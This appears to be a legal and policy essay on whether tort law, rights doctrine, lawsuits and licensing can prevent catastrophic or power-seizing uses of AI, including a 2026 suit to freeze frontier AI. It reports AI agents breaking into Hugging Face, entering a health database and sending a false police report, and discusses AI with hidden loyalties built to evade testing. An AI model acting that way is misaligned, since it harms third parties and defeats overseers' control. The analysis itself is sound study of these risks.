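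People who plan to seize power have strong reasons to avoid small incidents. Even if auditors discovered an AI system's hidden loyalty before a coup, a court would have no ordinary damages to multiply. Plotters who expect to succeed also don't expect to pay damages. The criminal law of treason has always had the same gap, because a state can punish traitors only if they fail.

The threat of damages might still influence the people around the plotter. A company's investors stand to lose a great deal if its chief executive attempts a coup and fails, so they have a reason to demand audits, but they may lack the power to get them. At Anthropic, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, according to the S-1. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects a majority of the directors, so any restraint would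 have to come largely from the trust.

Near-miss damages would do even less against a government, because taxpayers would pay them and the officials responsible might not care. Weil acknowledges that tort law starts to break down if the state takes over AI development, and adds that most ordinary regulation would too.

The two sides also agree that tort law deals poorly with political harm. Both cite election interference, which injures everyone a little but leaves few people with the kind of loss for which courts award money. A gradual seizure of power would pose much the same problem. Weil disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues mainly about accidents, and neither side offers a way for lawsuits to deter a coup that comes without warning.

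### The value of waiting

If damages cannot deter an irreversible harm, a government has to decide beforehand whether to allow the activity that might cause it. Two 1974 papers changed how economists think about such decisions: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Claude Henry. Both show that keeping the choice open has value when a step cannot be undone and better information may arrive later. A calculation that compares only acting now with never acting omits this value.

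Suppose a government could permanently hand its police force over to AI systems. There is a 90 percent chance that this does the country 100 worth of good and a 10 percent chance that it does 800 worth of harm. On average it is worth 90 minus 80, or 10, so a government that had to make a final decision today should go ahead.

But suppose the government could learn which case holds by waiting, and that waiting reduces the value of either outcome by 5. It would then automate the police only in the good case. That plan is worth 90 on average, or 85 after subtracting the 5 for delay, which is far better than the 10 from automating now. If the government learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble later, so waiting is worth only 10 minus 5, or 5.

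Even a small chance of learning can justify the delay. With these figures, waiting is the better choice if it has more than a 1 in 16 chance of revealing the answer. But if the loss from the delay were more than 80, perhaps because crime was out of control, the government should not wait even if it was sure to learn the truth.

The case for waiting depends mostly on the harm being irreversible. If the government could dismiss the AI police as soon as they caused trouble, the loss in the bad case might be only 20. Going ahead at once would then be worth 88, slightly more than waiting. This is the economic case for letting people try new things and correcting the mistakes in court, and it applies to most uses of AI.

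The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the calculation shows what the two camps should be arguing about. One question is whether researchers would use a pause in AI development to find out if a system is loyal. The pause is worth little if they can find this out only by building the next system. The other question is whether a rival would take the irreversible step in the meantime.

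### Precautions that cannot be undone

The same calculation applies to laws. Suppose a legislature is considering a permanent agency with the power to decide who may train large AI models. There is a 90 percent chance that the agency does 100 worth of good, and a 10 percent chance that a later government uses it to take control of AI for itself, doing 800 worth of harm. The permanent agency is again worth 10 on average. If making the agency temporary reduces its value by 5 in either case, it is worth up to 85, provided the legislature learns in time which case holds and can still let the agency lapse.

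Both rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates can therefore argue for keeping options open, but the strength of the argument depends on the details in each case. If the agency behaved well throughout its trial and a government abused it only after renewal, the legislature would have learned nothing from the trial. And if the danger from AI were close, a legislature that spent years deciding on an agency might permanently lose the chance to prevent anything.

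In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. But he warns that precautions can themselves be irreversible and carry catastrophic risks. His earlier book *Laws of Fear* (2005) applies this point to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which tell governments to avoid any step that might do serious harm. Regulating and failing to regulate can both do serious harm, so such a principle forbids every course of action.

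A government that feared an AI accident, for example, might close all the private AI companies and move their work into a single secure project. Fewer organisations could then lose control of a dangerous system, but anyone who wanted to seize power would need to capture only one project. A rule requiring every developer to let outsiders test its models for hidden loyalties would be much safer in this respect, because a later legislature could repeal it and it would not put anyone in command of the AI.

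## Prevention inside rights law

Judges can impose precautions too. In the Arkansas case, the judge protected disabled people's home care twelve days after they sued, long before ruling on whether the state had lawfully adopted its algorithm. Rights advocates often seek orders like this, and constitutions include other protections that apply before anyone suffers harm. But a court usually wants evidence that a particular harm is imminent, which is hard to provide for a danger that has no precedent.

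### Warrants, injunctions and interim measures

The most familiar preventive tool is the warrant. Under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, police generally need a judge's permission before they search a home. They must swear to facts that give them probable cause, and describe the place and what they expect to find. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended this requirement to the location records that phone companies keep. Police had obtained 127 days of Timothy Carpenter's location records without a warrant.

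A warrant requirement protects people who will never know the police were interested in them. Its weakness is that the judge hears only from the police. The magistrate who approved Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit did not know how poor the facial recognition evidence was, so the requirement did not protect him.

An injunction usually follows a hearing at which both sides can argue. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off Southern California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case, must show four things:

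1. The plaintiff is likely to win the case.
2. The plaintiff is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours the plaintiff.
4. The injunction is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court found the lower courts' standard, a mere possibility of irreparable harm, too lenient. It lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged, mainly because it thought realistic training mattered more to the public than the possible harm to marine mammals. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that courts had sometimes accepted a lower chance of harm when the plaintiff's case was very strong.

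*Winter* is a poor fit for catastrophic risks. An economist multiplies the chance of a harm by its size, so a 10 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship counts for a great deal. A judge who applies *Winter* strictly asks whether the harm is likely before weighing how bad it would be, so someone who proved a 10 percent chance would fail the second condition.

The European Court of Human Rights can order a government to hold off on an action while the court considers a case. Its rules reserve these orders, called *interim measures*, for exceptional cases with an imminent risk of irreparable harm to a right under the European Convention. Most involve people a government is about to deport. In June 2022 the court stopped Britain from sending an Iraqi asylum seeker to Rwanda, hours before the flight was due to leave.

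The court has also used interim measures to protect judges, a use closer to the problem of entrenchment. In December 2022 it told Poland to suspend the transfer of three Warsaw appeal judges from criminal to labour cases. The court had held since 2005 that interim measures are binding, but the Law and Justice government refused, which shows that even an early order depends on the government's willingness to obey it.

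### Divided power as a protection for individuals

Some constitutional protections work without anyone going to court. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison argued that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". He wanted the members of each branch of government to have the means and a personal motive to resist the others. He said that dividing power between the federal government and the states would add a "double security" for people's rights. Madison did not need to predict who would abuse power or how likely they were to try. Forethought's proposal to split control over military AI among several people and suppliers follows the same reasoning.

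Individuals can sometimes enforce these divisions. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under a law that implements the treaty against chemical weapons. Bond argued that the Constitution left such crimes to the states, but an appeals court held that only a state could make that argument. In *Bond v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Bond could make it herself. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that "Federalism secures the freedom of the individual," and he said the same of the separation of powers between the branches.

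Bond could raise the argument because she faced prison. Kennedy stressed that the ordinary rules of standing still applied, so a citizen who merely feared that one person was gaining too much power could not have sued.

### Proving an injury that has not happened

In 2008 Congress allowed US intelligence agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. Amnesty International and other lawyers, journalists and activists sued on the day the law took effect. Their work involved talking to people the agencies might well be watching, such as the relatives of terrorism suspects.

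In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed the plaintiffs' challenge to a new surveillance law by five votes to four. It held that a future injury must be "certainly impending" to give someone standing. Justice Samuel Alito listed five things that would all have to happen before the plaintiffs were injured: the government would have to target their contacts, use the new law rather than another of its powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting messages, and catch the plaintiffs' own conversations among them. Long chains like this are hard to prove even when every step is probable. If each step had an independent 80 percent chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time.

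Some plaintiffs had paid to fly abroad and talk in person. The majority did not count this cost as an injury, because otherwise anyone could gain standing by spending money to guard against a feared harm. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought that interception of the plaintiffs' messages was about as likely as most events that common sense lets us predict. Less than four months later, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing how extensive the surveillance was. The plaintiffs had needed that evidence before the ruling, when the government was keeping it secret.

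The test is slightly less strict than the phrase "certainly impending" suggests. The majority acknowledged that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and the Court used that wording again in 2014. Even a past injury may not be enough to let someone seek an injunction. In 1976 Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed him to seek damages but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again.

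Someone who sued to stop a government from buying robot soldiers would have to rely on a longer chain of possibilities than Amnesty did. The harm would occur only if the robots worked, a leader wanted to misuse them, the safeguards failed, and the rest of the army stood aside. If the plan depended on a hidden loyalty, the plaintiff would also have to prove that the loyalty existed, even though the plotters had designed it to go undetected in testing.

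The European Court of Human Rights has taken a different approach to secrecy, under which a government cannot avoid review by keeping its victims unaware. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the court heard a Russian editor's challenge to phone surveillance although he could not prove that anyone had listened to his calls. It reasoned that the surveillance law affected everyone with a phone, and that Russia gave people who suspected they were being monitored no effective way to complain.

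### Whom an order protects

A plaintiff with standing may still win protection only for themselves. In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop recognising the citizenship of some children born in the United States, including many whose parents were in the country illegally. Several district judges blocked the order nationwide. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that federal judges probably have no power to issue such universal injunctions. Judges may give each plaintiff complete relief but should go no further.

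The ruling still allows some court orders that protect many people. Within two weeks, a judge in New Hampshire blocked the citizenship order again in a class action on behalf of the children it affected. Some orders also cannot help the person who sued without helping others. Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave the example of someone who sues a neighbour for playing loud music. The judge can only order the neighbour to turn it down, which makes the street quieter for everyone.

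Whether an order can be limited to the plaintiff affects which AI safeguards a federal court could impose. If a disabled woman sued to keep an untested AI system from deciding her benefits, a judge could have an official decide her case and leave the system to decide everyone else's. But a court can't halt the training of a dangerous model for only one plaintiff, so an order protecting her would also protect people who hadn't sued.

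The Dutch case against SyRI, a program for detecting welfare fraud, avoided both of these American obstacles. Several civil society groups and two writers brought the case, and a trade union federation joined them. Dutch law lets foundations and associations sue to protect interests that many people share, so they did not need to find someone whom SyRI had wrongly accused. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life and was not binding, which protected everyone in the Netherlands.

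The government had refused to disclose how SyRI calculated risk, so the judges in The Hague could not check whether the program was accurate or discriminated against poor and immigrant neighbourhoods. They held that legislation this opaque did not strike a fair balance, and the state did not appeal. Secrecy helped the plaintiffs here, whereas the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lost because they could not prove what the government was doing. But SyRI already existed and several cities had used it, so the Dutch court did not have to predict whether anyone would build it.

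### Germany's climate ruling

The most ambitious preventive ruling on rights is *Neubauer*, which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court issued in March 2021. The climate activist Luisa Neubauer and other complainants challenged the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019, which required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 55 percent below their 1990 level by 2030 and to become climate neutral by 2050. The Act set yearly limits until 2030, but for later years it only required the government to set further limits in 2025.

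The complainants mainly argued that the state was failing in its duty to protect their lives, health and property. *The 'Advance Interference-Like Effect' of Climate Targets* (Minnerop, 2021) explains why this argument failed. German courts let the legislature choose how to protect people, and step in only if its measures are missing, plainly unsuitable or far too weak. They are much stricter when the state restricts a freedom, because the state must then justify the restriction. But a law allowing emissions did not seem to restrict anyone.

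The court found a restriction by treating emissions as a budget. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that any limit on warming implies a limit on the total that people can ever emit. Germany's Advisory Council on the Environment had calculated that the country could emit 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. This was its share, by population, of a global budget that gave a 67 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C.

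The Act allowed Germany to use more than 85 percent of that amount by 2030. Less than a billion tonnes would remain, barely enough for one more year. Article 20a of the German constitution, which requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations, would then oblige the state to cut emissions drastically. Almost everything people do, from heating a flat to driving to work, still causes emissions, so the cuts would severely restrict their freedom. They would also leave less time to develop cleaner alternatives.

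So a law that permitted emissions in the 2020s had already irreversibly limited the freedom people could have in the 2030s. The court called this an *advance interference-like effect*. The constitution itself would require the later restrictions, so the effect was legal as well as practical. The state therefore had to justify the Act as strictly as if it already restricted those freedoms. It could not, because the Act left too much of the burden to the years after 2030.

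The German court was also more generous about standing than the US Supreme Court in *Clapper*. It allowed people to complain of a violation that was imminent but had not yet begun, even if millions of others were in the same position. But it turned away two environmental associations because German law gave them no right to bring such a complaint. It also held that complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not object to future restrictions on life in Germany.

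The court's order was modest. It left the Act in force and required no further emissions cuts before 2030, but gave parliament until the end of 2022 to set out in law how emissions would fall after 2030. Parliament could not leave this to the government, because choices that affect freedom so deeply need a public debate and a statute.

Politicians did more than the court had asked. Within two weeks of the ruling's publication, the government announced tougher targets, which became law that summer. Germany would cut emissions by 65 percent by 2030 and 88 percent by 2040, and become climate neutral by 2045. Climate was one of the main themes of the election due that September, so the ruling was probably only part of the reason for the change.

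Minnerop admires the court's creativity but doubts that its solution matches the problem. If Germany uses up most of its carbon budget by 2030, a detailed plan for the following years will not restore it. The court also accepted the 1.75°C limit, although the Paris Agreement commits countries to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. By treating the budget as freedom to be shared fairly over time, the court protected people's future opportunities to emit carbon more than it protected the climate. Minnerop would have asked whether Germany was emitting as little as it could.

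### Entrenchment has no carbon budget

The court's later case law suggests that a similar complaint could not stop a government from making itself impossible to remove. In January 2022 the court rejected complaints from young people who wanted Germany's federal states to pass stronger climate laws. The doctrine did not apply even in these climate cases, because nobody had given the individual states even a rough emissions budget, and without one the judges could not say that a state's emissions would force restrictions on its residents later.

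Suppose a country has 300,000 police officers and passes a law that lets a minister replace them all with AI. If the country can train 15,000 new officers a year, it would need twenty years to rebuild a human force. A court could count this loss much as the German judges counted tonnes of carbon. But the count would not show that anyone would lose their freedom. That would depend on whom the AI obeyed and what the minister wanted, and nobody has a way to calculate a loss of freedom from the number of robots purchased.

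Under the German Act, people would lose freedom because a later government obeyed the constitution. In a coup, a leader would take away their freedom by breaking the constitution, so no court could find that the law already required the loss.

Another part of *Neubauer* fits better. The court accepted that the real budget might be larger or smaller than estimated. It held that when scientists are unsure about serious or irreversible environmental damage, the legislature must take account of mere indications of it, if they are reliable enough. Catastrophic-risk advocates would like courts to apply this standard to AI. But the standard comes from Article 20a, which protects the natural foundations of life and animals, not democratic institutions.

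German law may offer a more direct route through the right to vote. In its 1993 ruling on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, the Constitutional Court allowed citizens to argue that parliament could give away so much power that their votes would no longer matter. They lost, but in 2009 the court required parliament to keep a larger role in European decisions under the Treaty of Lisbon. Neither case relied on a measured budget. A voter could perhaps make the same argument against a law giving one official sole command of an AI police force. This would greatly extend the doctrine, and it would not help against a leader who took control in secret.

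### The suit to stop frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco asking the court to prevent a catastrophe. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. The law allows for prevention because a judge can stop anyone who engages or "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, though private plaintiffs cannot win damages under it.

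The plaintiffs argue that the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, a legal wrong that covers harm to the health or property of a whole community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they want the court to find unlawful:

- using AI systems to improve AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement
- trying to build AI that is as capable as humans, or more so
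- deploying powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
- deploying AI that its developers could lose control of

The nonprofits ask for two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had on the day of the filing. The other would bar AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into more capable systems.

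Some of the evidence is about harm that has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. It adds that AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The rest of the evidence is about the future and relies heavily on the companies' own statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

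Standing will be the first obstacle. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that the unfair practice cost it money or property. According to Swenson, the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. *Clapper* suggests that a federal court would reject this argument because they chose to divert the resources. But the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The court held that diverted resources count if the organisation was pursuing a genuine mission it already had and did not spend them on the lawsuit itself.

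That ruling gives the nonprofits a reasonable chance of getting past this stage. It may help Public Citizen, which has campaigned on many consumer issues for decades, more than the Alliance for Secure AI, because a group that exists to work on AI will find it harder to argue that AI drew it away from other work.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have to show any loss, because the law lets him sue on behalf of the public. Four days after the nonprofits sued, he brought his own case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

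Bonta also relies on public nuisance, but he asks for less. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on what went wrong.

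Causation is a bigger problem for the nonprofits than for Bonta. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face, so a judge could sensibly order it to contain and monitor its experiments better. The nonprofits need to show that any more capable model from any of the five developers would be a nuisance. Amodei's 25 percent figure does not show this, because it applies to the whole future of AI and not to Anthropic's next model. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial, but argues that the plaintiffs tend to confuse not fully understanding a system with being unable to control it. Regulators allow people to take new medicines even though nobody can predict everything those medicines will do.

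California courts have applied public nuisance law broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older houses because they had promoted it for indoor use decades earlier. But lead paint had already poisoned many children, while the nonprofits are asking for a broader order on the basis of smaller injuries. They are doing so because nobody could sue after the injury they fear most.

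If they asked for a preliminary injunction, they would have one advantage over plaintiffs in federal court. California judges consider the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm each side would suffer in the meantime, rather than applying the federal *Winter* test, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other. This gives judges more freedom to act on a harm that is unlikely but enormous. The companies would answer that a freeze would cost them billions of dollars and deny the public new medicines and other benefits.

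A judge might also decide that a court should not settle the question. California courts can decline to hear an unfair competition claim that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and whether to halt an entire technology is a very large policy question. The federal government has started to address it, though weakly. In September OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but according to EconoTimes the accord has no mandatory timeline or sanctions.

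Enforcing the freeze would be difficult even if the judge wanted to impose it. A new model might be better than the old one at chemistry and worse at writing code, and a company can't obey the order if it can't tell whether the order covers that model. The court would probably need its own experts to test every new model, and would gradually become a regulator run by one judge. The second order is clearer, because a company should know whether an AI system is directing its research, but the order would still have to specify how much human supervision is enough.

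By November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters.

Other cases may test the same ideas sooner. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The judge had not decided by mid-November, but after the filing OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since OpenAI had its own reasons to worry after the summer's incidents. If it did, Florida got part of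 what it asked for without a ruling.

Eight other states that sued OpenAI in October want a court order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Nobody knows how to ensure that, so the order would amount to a ban for now.

Bot Mutiny mentions another lawsuit that makes the opposite complaint, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Some of their chief executives have said they would support a slowdown, but competitors who arrange one privately risk breaking competition law. A court order binding all five developers would remove that risk, and none of them would fall behind the others by obeying it.

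They could still fall behind developers that the order did not cover, such as those in China. The order also would not bind the US government, which could continue to build AI for its own police and armed forces. This gap is serious for anyone who fears a head of state more than a company. The companies may also argue that banning the release of a model is a *prior restraint*, a ban on speech before it occurs, which US courts presume to be unconstitutional.

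## The dangers of licensing and prior approval

A ban on releasing new models would be an extreme form of prior restraint. A licence is milder, because developers may go ahead once an official agrees. But rights advocates distrust licences too, for reasons that apply well beyond speech.

Suppose a university team wants to release a model that helps doctors read scans, and the law requires a licence first. The licensing official does not have to find that the team has harmed anyone. If the official never acts on the application, the team cannot release the model, so delay has the same effect as a refusal, but nobody has to justify it. If the official refuses, perhaps because the model might help someone design a weapon, the team has to show that this would never have happened.

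Tests cannot prove that a model is harmless, and a harmless model may fail some of them by chance. If an agency ran thirty independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, about 79 percent of harmless models would fail at least one. Officials also have a personal reason to refuse approval. The public would blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster, but patients would never learn that a refusal had kept them from getting a better diagnosis.

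### Newspapers, films and code

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the leading American case on prior restraint, the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a state law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The nonprofits now invoke the same legal category against AI developers. A judge had used the law to bar Jay Near from publishing the *Saturday Press*, which mixed antisemitic abuse with claims that officials in Minneapolis were protecting gangsters. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that officials who thought a newspaper had defamed them could sue it afterwards. He accepted a few exceptions, such as stopping a paper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

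Courts have kept the exceptions narrow. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it could not show that publication would surely do the country direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative risk, even an existential one.

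A state may sometimes require permission in advance if it follows a strict procedure. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have approved the film, but convicted him for not asking. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction, partly because anyone who challenged the censors might wait months for a judge. It allowed censors to review films in advance only on these conditions:

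- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either approve the film or ask a court to ban it.
- Until the court decides, the censor may only keep things as they are, and only briefly.
- The court must decide promptly.

Under these rules, a censor cannot block a film by ignoring it. The Supreme Court later held that the rules do not apply to permits that do not depend on what someone wants to say, such as a permit for a large gathering in a park.

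In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) a federal appeals court ruled for him. It held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint without the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they had referred an application to the president, and an applicant could not get meaningful court review.

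*Bernstein* does not bind other courts, because the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling. The government then loosened its rules. By that time the Commerce Department ran the licensing, under the same body of export regulations that it used against Anthropic in 2026.

### Objections to licensing AI

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Bernstein's lawsuit. In 2025 it told the US government that rules for generative AI should be narrow and proportionate to actual harms, and criticised lawmakers for drafting sweeping regulations based on speculation. It also opposed "AI licensing schemes" that entrench the biggest companies. EFF was referring to copyright licences, which would make developers pay to train models on other people's work, but a government permit could have a similar effect. A permit that cost every applicant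 $10 million would barely affect a trillion-dollar company but would shut out most universities.

EFF is much more willing to accept prevention when it restrains the state. It wants agencies to let the public comment before adopting AI that makes decisions about people, so that nobody loses a job or is refused asylum because of a secret, untested algorithm.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to change society slowly, doubt that licensing can work. In a 2023 essay, *Licensing Is Neither Feasible nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks*, they argued that the cost of training a model with given abilities keeps falling, so a government would have to police more and more developers. If a dangerous model cost $100 million to train today and the cost fell by two-thirds a year, it would cost about $1.2 million in four years, which thousands of organisations could afford. The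 government would then have to monitor computing power on a vast scale.

They also expected licensing to leave fewer companies in the market. If most of the economy ran on two or three models, one security flaw could affect everyone, and a handful of executives would decide what AI may say.

People who favour licences can accept this arithmetic. They would answer that a four-year delay is useful because banks and hospitals could fix the weaknesses that such a model would exploit. This answer is good for cyberattacks but less convincing for a danger that nobody knows how to defend against, since the delay then helps only if researchers find a defence in time.

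In 2024 the libertarian Cato Institute objected on constitutional grounds to a model bill, which it said imposed a prior restraint on AI developers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that if a company needs government approval to earn revenue, an administration can demand concessions in return. The first concession might serve the public, but a later one might concern what the model says about the president.

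### The case for a licence

Some rights campaigners want licensing anyway. Encode Justice, a youth group that began by opposing biased algorithms, joined the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, in an October 2023 open letter supporting a federal licensing system. Evaluators would check powerful models for discrimination and manipulation, as well as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Before deploying a system, a developer would have to show that it was safe and fair and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

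This reverses *Freedman*, which put the burden of proof on the government. The reversal is normal for dangerous products. A drug company, for example, has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective, because it knows the medicine best and a mistake could kill people. Much of the constitutional dispute is therefore about whether a model is more like a medicine or a film.

Mark and Scher, who work for organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk, think a licence could survive in court. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because researchers write and discuss them. It probably does not protect a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, because nobody uses them to express ideas to other people. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, takes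 the same view of weights. A different Lawfare article argues that language models are models of human expression, and so have a claim to be "pure speech". The Supreme Court has not decided the question.

Mark and Scher argue that even if the First Amendment applies, a licence could be lawful with clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The level of scrutiny would then depend on what the safety tests examine. If officials test how a model behaves, such as whether it tries to gain power, a judge might treat the rule as neutral about content, and the government would need only an important interest. The government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule if the tests examine what the model writes, such as instructions for a biological weapon.

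Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) for the harder test. A human rights group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the US government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court let the government forbid this without proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. The comparison is limited because both organisations had long records of violence. Mark and Scher also concede that some courts may find loss of control over AI too abstract. Writing in September 2025, they could also say that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 give a government more evidence to show a judge, but they were not close to a catastrophe.

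Their argument supports a narrower licence than the open letter proposes. A test for discrimination or manipulation examines a model's output, so it would probably face the stricter standard. The letter's proposal would also require the developer to prove safety. These tests, which some rights advocates want, might therefore be the easiest part of a licensing law to challenge.

Mark and Scher also think only Congress could create the licence, and that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) would include First Amendment protections in any licence for weights, whether or not courts decide weights are speech.

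### An unwritten licence

In 2026, without Congress passing a law, the United States acquired what Conner's Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published its framework, so Conner can only ask which models it covers, who may read it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). National security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and developers may choose to find out whether an unreleased model qualifies for review, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order expressly disclaims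 any mandatory licence. In Just Security on June 8, J. Benton Heath argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and predicted that courts would immediately block an attempt.

Four days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to withdraw both until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026), which campaigns on civil liberties and democracy, called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable. A company that does not know its users' nationality can obey such a ban only by blocking everyone.

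On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration gave the go-ahead for a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

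The administration finished its framework in early August and described it privately to AI executives. It reportedly covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and exempts American models that anyone can download (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

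If that account is right, the framework fits the fear about leverage much better than the fear that licences protect the largest firms. Officials now have informal influence over when the three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, can sell their best products. The framework does not fit the second fear because it is most likely to affect those three companies, and many smaller ones escape it.

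### Notice, reasons and appeal

Anthropic had little warning of the June action. A developer who read the order on June 11 would have found a promise that no licence was necessary. The export rules would have given little warning either. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review's blog, the category that would have covered model weights came from a Biden-era regulation that the Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025. The department could instead treat a foreigner's use of a model inside the United States as an export. This theory is also doubtful, according to the essay, because the department has said that potential access to something is not a release, and a model's future answers do not exist yet.

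The government's general reason was security. But it chose to measure hacking ability with a classified benchmark, so outsiders cannot check whether a restricted model was more dangerous than one it allowed.

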